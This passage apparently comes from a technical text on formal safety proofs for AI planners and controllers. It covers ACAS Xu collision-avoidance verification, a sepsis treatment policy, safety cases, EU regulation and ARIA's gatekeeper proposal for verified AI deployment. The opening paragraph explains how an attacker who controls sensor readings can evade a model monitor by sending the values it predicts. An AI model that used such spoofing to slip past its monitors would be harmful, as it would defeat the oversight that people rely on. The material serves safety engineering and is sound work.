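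A proof that covers every gauge error of up to one unit also covers an attacker who can shift the reading by one unit, but a proof based on error probabilities does not. Suppose the gauge randomly reads one unit too high once in 100 readings. A robot with 4 units and task B outstanding then has a 1% chance of running B by mistake. An attacker can wait until the robot is in that state and then raise the reading, which makes the mistake certain. An attacker who controls every reading can also send the values that the model predicts, so the model monitor never raises an alarm. Detecting this requires a measurement that the attacker cannot change, such as one from a separate voltage sensor with no network connection.

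## Guarantees in safety-critical decision support

Many planners only advise. A collision-avoidance system tells a pilot to turn, or a treatment policy suggests a dose to a doctor, and a person decides what to do. A proof about the recommendations then does not cover the decision, the time it takes or the choice to do something else. Three questions help to establish what such a guarantee is worth:

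- What exactly is proved?
- Who acts on the recommendation, and how quickly?
- What happens when the system finds no safe plan?

### When a person makes the decision

A recommendation that is safe when the system makes it can become unsafe while the robot waits for approval. Suppose an operator has to approve each of the robot's actions, and waiting uses 1 unit of charge per step. The robot has 6 units and only task C left, so the policy recommends running C, which would leave 1 unit. If the operator approves one step later, the robot starts C with 5 units and the battery goes flat.

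An engineer can include the approval delay in the environment model. If approval may take up to *d* steps, the system should recommend C only at 6 + *d* units or more. Alternatively, the software can recheck the action at the moment of approval and withdraw outdated advice.

Operator overrides are hard to cover because a multi-step proof about the policy applies only to runs in which the operator follows every recommendation. If an operator follows each recommendation with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the chance of following 20 in a row is about 36%. The system can instead show the operator every action that a shield permits. The proof then covers any action the operator picks from that list, but not actions outside it.

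Blocking all other actions would close this gap, but it would also remove a protection against errors in the model. An operator who can see that someone has unplugged the charger is right to reject the advice to charge. Designers therefore have to decide whether the person or the model is more likely to be wrong in a given situation.

When the system has no safe plan to offer, the user needs to know why, and a single message such as "no plan available" does not distinguish between the possible reasons. The search may have proved that no safe plan exists in the model, in which case someone has to change the situation, for example by bringing a robot a fresh battery. The search may have run out of time, so a safe plan could still exist. Or the current state may lie outside the conditions assumed by the safety proof, in which case even a plan that looks safe is not guaranteed to be safe.

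### What the ACAS Xu networks replace

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises a remote pilot to turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second (weak) or 3 degrees per second (strong), or reports "clear of conflict". A related system for large crewed aircraft, ACAS Xa, advises pilots to climb or descend.

Engineers computed the advice in advance by solving a Markov decision process and stored the resulting scores in a table. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) gives the table's size as over 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. Researchers therefore proposed replacing it with 45 neural networks that need about 3 megabytes. The results below concern early prototypes of these networks, so they are not evidence that the table-based system is unsafe.

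Each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation has its own network. Each network has 300 ReLUs and receives the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the *intruder*), the intruder's relative heading, and both aircraft's speeds. It gives each advisory a score, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

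### Proofs about single advisories

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verification procedure and used it to check ten properties of these networks. The table shows seven of these properties. The procedure proved the other three, each of which concerned one network. Wu and colleagues explain that Marabou began as a re-implementation of this procedure.

| Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|
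| Intruder far away and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timeouts |
| Similar to the above | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | Both proved for all 42 networks checked |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for the one network checked |
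| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Timeout on the one network checked |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated by the one network checked |

The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so a turn can remain the preferred advice even when the intruder is far away. The specification was wrong, even though people who knew the system had written it. The violation in the last row was a real discrepancy between the network and the original table. Signs of it had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

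None of these properties is defined in terms of collisions. A network can correctly advise a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead, yet give that advice too late or reverse it a few seconds later.

### Collisions in the closed loop

An analysis of whether the advice prevents collisions has to include the movement of the aircraft. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions favour the system, so if the networks fail under them, a slow pilot or a bad sensor cannot be the cause.

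Their method works backwards from a near mid-air collision, which they define as a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation:

1. Divide all such states into small groups.
2. For each group and each advisory, compute where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Keep only the earlier states in which the networks would have given that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active.

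If the search reaches that distance, it has found an encounter that ends in a near collision. To make step 3 feasible, Bak and Tran round the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. The program then only has to run the networks on a finite number of inputs, so the size of the networks hardly matters. A proof applies only to the system with rounding. Bak and Tran replayed the failures they found using the original networks, and these failures also occur in the original system.

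The first search divided the collision states into 1,267,200 groups and usually found a failure within a minute. In one encounter, a slow aircraft turns as soon as a fast intruder comes into range but cannot get out of the way in time, though an earlier warning might help. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turns it back into a collision that the pilot would have avoided without the system.

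Bak and Tran then looked for conditions under which they could prove safety. When they limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the rounded system passed all 3.7 million checks in about 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, the original networks could still cause a collision. The proof applies only at speeds of about 1,100 kilometres per hour or more, faster than airliners cruise, so it is of little practical use for drones.

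The proof also tests for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft flying toward each other, each at 1,200 feet per second, could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between two tests. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

Simulation finds some of these failures too. In batches of 1.5 million random encounters at the same altitude, an average of 17 ended in a near collision, or about one in 88,000. With changing altitude, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million. Across 150 million same-altitude simulations, no failure occurred with the system's own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882. The original developers' simulations estimated how much the system reduces risk overall, and they included realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, which the backward search leaves out. A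 system can reduce overall risk and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

### Late and imprecise pilots

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) added the pilot to the model. They built two simplified systems inspired by early versions of ACAS Xa and Xu. Their method divides the possible encounters into small cells, uses a network verifier to find every advisory that could occur in each cell, and follows all the possible consequences. Because the method over-approximates, it can prove safety but cannot confirm a collision.

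The safety proof for the system that advises pilots to climb or descend depends on how far a pilot's acceleration may differ from the expected value, which is 12.2 feet per second squared for an ordinary advisory. The other aircraft is assumed to fly level, and a vertical separation below 100 feet counts as unsafe. If pilots respond exactly as expected, the aircraft are at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation. If their acceleration deviates by up to 5 feet per second squared, the minimum falls to 101 feet and the proof still holds. If it deviates by up to 6, the minimum falls to 12 feet and the proof fails.

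Pilot delay caused a different problem. Julian and Kochenderfer assumed that the pilot may be following any advisory from the past three seconds. Suppose the intruder is slightly above and the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb. The aircraft passes above the intruder, so the system may now advise a climb just as the pilot starts to descend. The pilot can keep following outdated advice in this way until a collision becomes possible.

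Preventing the system from reversing its advice more than once solved this. With this rule, the proof succeeds even with a three-second delay, but it still doesn't cover a pilot who ignores the advice completely.

Even when the advice is "clear of conflict", the proof with no deviations assumes that the pilot accelerates up or down by at most 3 feet per second squared, although the model used to compute the original advice allows 10.7. The proof therefore does not cover a pilot who manoeuvres more sharply than this when there is no warning.

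In the system that advises turns, the first networks were safe only if both aircraft turned exactly as expected. Retrained networks gave more cautious advice and tolerated deviations of 0.2 degrees per second, but they also issued more alerts. If frequent alerts make pilots respond more slowly, the assumption about pilot delay could fail.

These networks also always return an advisory, because the system picks the one with the highest score. They have no output for "no safe manoeuvre exists". An intruder at least as fast and agile as the pilot's own aircraft can force a collision whatever the system advises. A separate check could warn the pilot when the aircraft enters a state that the proof does not cover, ideally while there is still time to leave it.

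### A treatment policy for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors have to adjust its treatment repeatedly. Gross checked a learned treatment policy with COOL-MC and the model checker Storm. The environment model is a public benchmark built from about 17,000 patient records from 2001 to 2012 in the MIMIC-III database. It groups patients' conditions into 716 states and has 25 actions. Each action combines one of five dose levels of intravenous fluids with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

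The main property was the probability of 90-day survival. Storm calculated 87.51% for the trained policy, averaged over admitted patients. No policy can do better in this model, and the worst possible policy would achieve 63.3%.

The perfect score is less impressive because the network first learned to imitate an optimal policy computed by Storm, and during further training a shield replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. "Safe" therefore meant "best for average survival". It did not mean, for instance, that the policy never withholds vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure, which Gross says the tool could check.

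A further analysis found that in 93.4% of states, the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours influenced the policy's choice more than any other input. The policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. This works in the model, where past doses and the patient's condition are correlated, but it could fail in a hospital that doses differently, and the survival figure does not reflect that risk.

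The policy's proof does not model the doctor's decision to accept or reject its recommendations. The bounds of 63.3% and 87.51% give a much weaker guarantee than the policy's own figure, but they hold for all policies. They therefore still apply if the doctor accepts some recommendations and rejects others, as long as the model is correct and the doctor decides on the information it contains.

There is no completely safe plan to fall back on, because about one patient in eight dies in the model even under the best policy. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and what to compare it with. The policy has not been used on patients, and the benchmark's developers warn against using the benchmark to draw conclusions about medical practice.

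### Power grids and supply chains

In energy, the 2025 work on AC optimal power flow uses a model built from the grid's equations and limits instead of records of past decisions. The property is an upper bound on how far a neural network's proposed generator settings can violate those limits. Training with this bound made the worst violations much smaller but did not eliminate them. These results come from an experiment rather than control-room use.

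An operator should therefore check the network's answer before applying it. A conventional program can test each proposal against the grid equations, as a plan validator checks a plan. If the proposal fails, the operator can run the slower optimizer, or keep the current settings if they are still safe for the new demand. The fallback has to finish before the next decision is due.

Other infrastructure projects are at an earlier stage. The web page for *Safeguarded AI*, a British research programme run by ARIA, describes a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of supply processes. It is now developing and testing tools with industrial partners.

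### How a proof enters a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A proof can support one step of this argument, while tests and operating limits support the premises. A safety case for a collision-avoidance system might include these claims:

| Claim | Main evidence | Safeguard in operation |
|---|---|---|
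| Advice prevents collisions if pilots respond within three seconds | Closed-loop proof | Warning when the aircraft leaves the proved conditions |
| Pilots respond within three seconds | Trials in a flight simulator | Training and records of response times |
| The aircraft stays within the proved speeds | Operating limit in the flight manual | Automatic speed check |
| Sensor errors stay within the assumed range | Flight tests | Comparison with a second sensor |
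| The installed networks are the ones proved | Cryptographic hash | Check at start-up |

The weakest part of a safety case limits the strength of its overall claim. Suppose a proof about the networks assumes that pilots respond in time, and they do so in all of 3,000 simulator trials. If the trials resemble real encounters, the rate of late responses is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Even a perfect proof cannot lower this limit on how often encounters fall outside its conditions. Better evidence about pilots would then improve the safety case more than another proof about the networks.

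A regulator also needs a reason to believe that the proof applies to the system installed on the aircraft. In *Safeguarded AI*, the British programme's 2026 thesis, Ammann points out that a proof's value depends on which parties are willing to act on it. Some of those parties may need to check a certificate without seeing confidential product details.

### European guidance and law

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes systems that assist a person, systems that work in a team with a person, and more independent automation. In its March 2024 concept paper, which covers the first two, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a machine-learning system will operate, manage the training data, and show that the trained model behaves reliably within those conditions. The agency treats formal methods as one possible source of evidence, alongside testing. ForMuLA,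 a 2023 report by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, examines where such methods can help.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it does not require a formal proof. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Because they must be free to reject the system's advice, a proof that holds only if everyone follows that advice fits poorly with the Act.

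The Act's duties for the high-risk uses it lists start on 2 December 2027. These uses include safety components in electricity supply and road traffic. The duties for AI built into certain regulated products start on 2 August 2028. These duties mostly don't apply directly to aircraft equipment, because the Act leaves it to aviation law to take the requirements into account.

### Making proofs a condition for deployment

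In 2024, David Dalrymple and co-authors proposed a much broader use of proofs, called *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three components: a *world model* that describes how actions affect the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification in the world model. A planning system could then use a plan or policy only with a proof that its risk stays within a stated limit.

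The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, supports this research with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The programme's leaders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a *gatekeeper*, which lets through only actions verified as safe.

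That plan has changed considerably. ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialized machine learning for the programme. In the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, so he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway. According to Ammann, who now directs the programme, £18 million moved from this work to tools for modelling and proof.

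ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy and transport, though the first-round projects continue to their scheduled end. The main application is now cybersecurity, and ARIA sought teams to build verified security components or attack them in a funding call that closed on 1 July 2026. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the aim is now to make society more resilient.

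### Objections to the proposal

One objection is that nobody can write an adequate model of the world. The sepsis benchmark reduces every patient to one of 716 states, and a planner with wider powers would need models of markets, institutions and people. In reply, Ammann proposes using models that include uncertainty, even where nobody can assign probabilities, and monitoring whether observations still fit them. This is convincing for a power grid, because engineers know its physics well. But a model of a whole society might have to permit such a wide range of behaviour that no useful plan would pass verification.

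Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. The programme is developing tools that look for hidden assumptions and show users edge cases. Such tools might have exposed an incorrect ACAS Xu property before the verifier found 35 violations of it. They cannot settle how much risk a patient should accept, but the programme also studies how the people affected could agree on acceptable risks.

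Scale is a further difficulty. Manganaris and colleagues observe that the complexity of learned robot policies makes them useful but also seems to limit confidence in them. The ACAS Xu networks have only 300 neurons each, yet attempts to verify some properties timed out. Ammann argues that AI can search for certificates, which are much easier to check than to find. Changing the system can also help. Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis of turning advice at fixed speeds took 227 processor-hours. Bak and Tran rounded the networks' inputs and proved safety at the same speeds in about a minute, even though their networks were larger. Neither approach ensures that every safe system has a short certificate.

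A gatekeeper also protects people only if dangerous AI is not available without one. ARIA originally assumed that such AI might not become openly available, but now says that events have disproved this. Better proofs cannot solve this problem, because developers can leave the gatekeeper out.

These objections are weaker against verified software, the programme's new focus, than against a gatekeeper for every powerful AI system. A programming language has exact rules, so a model of a program can be much more accurate than a model of a patient. A proof about software also remains useful even if other developers don't prove anything about theirs.
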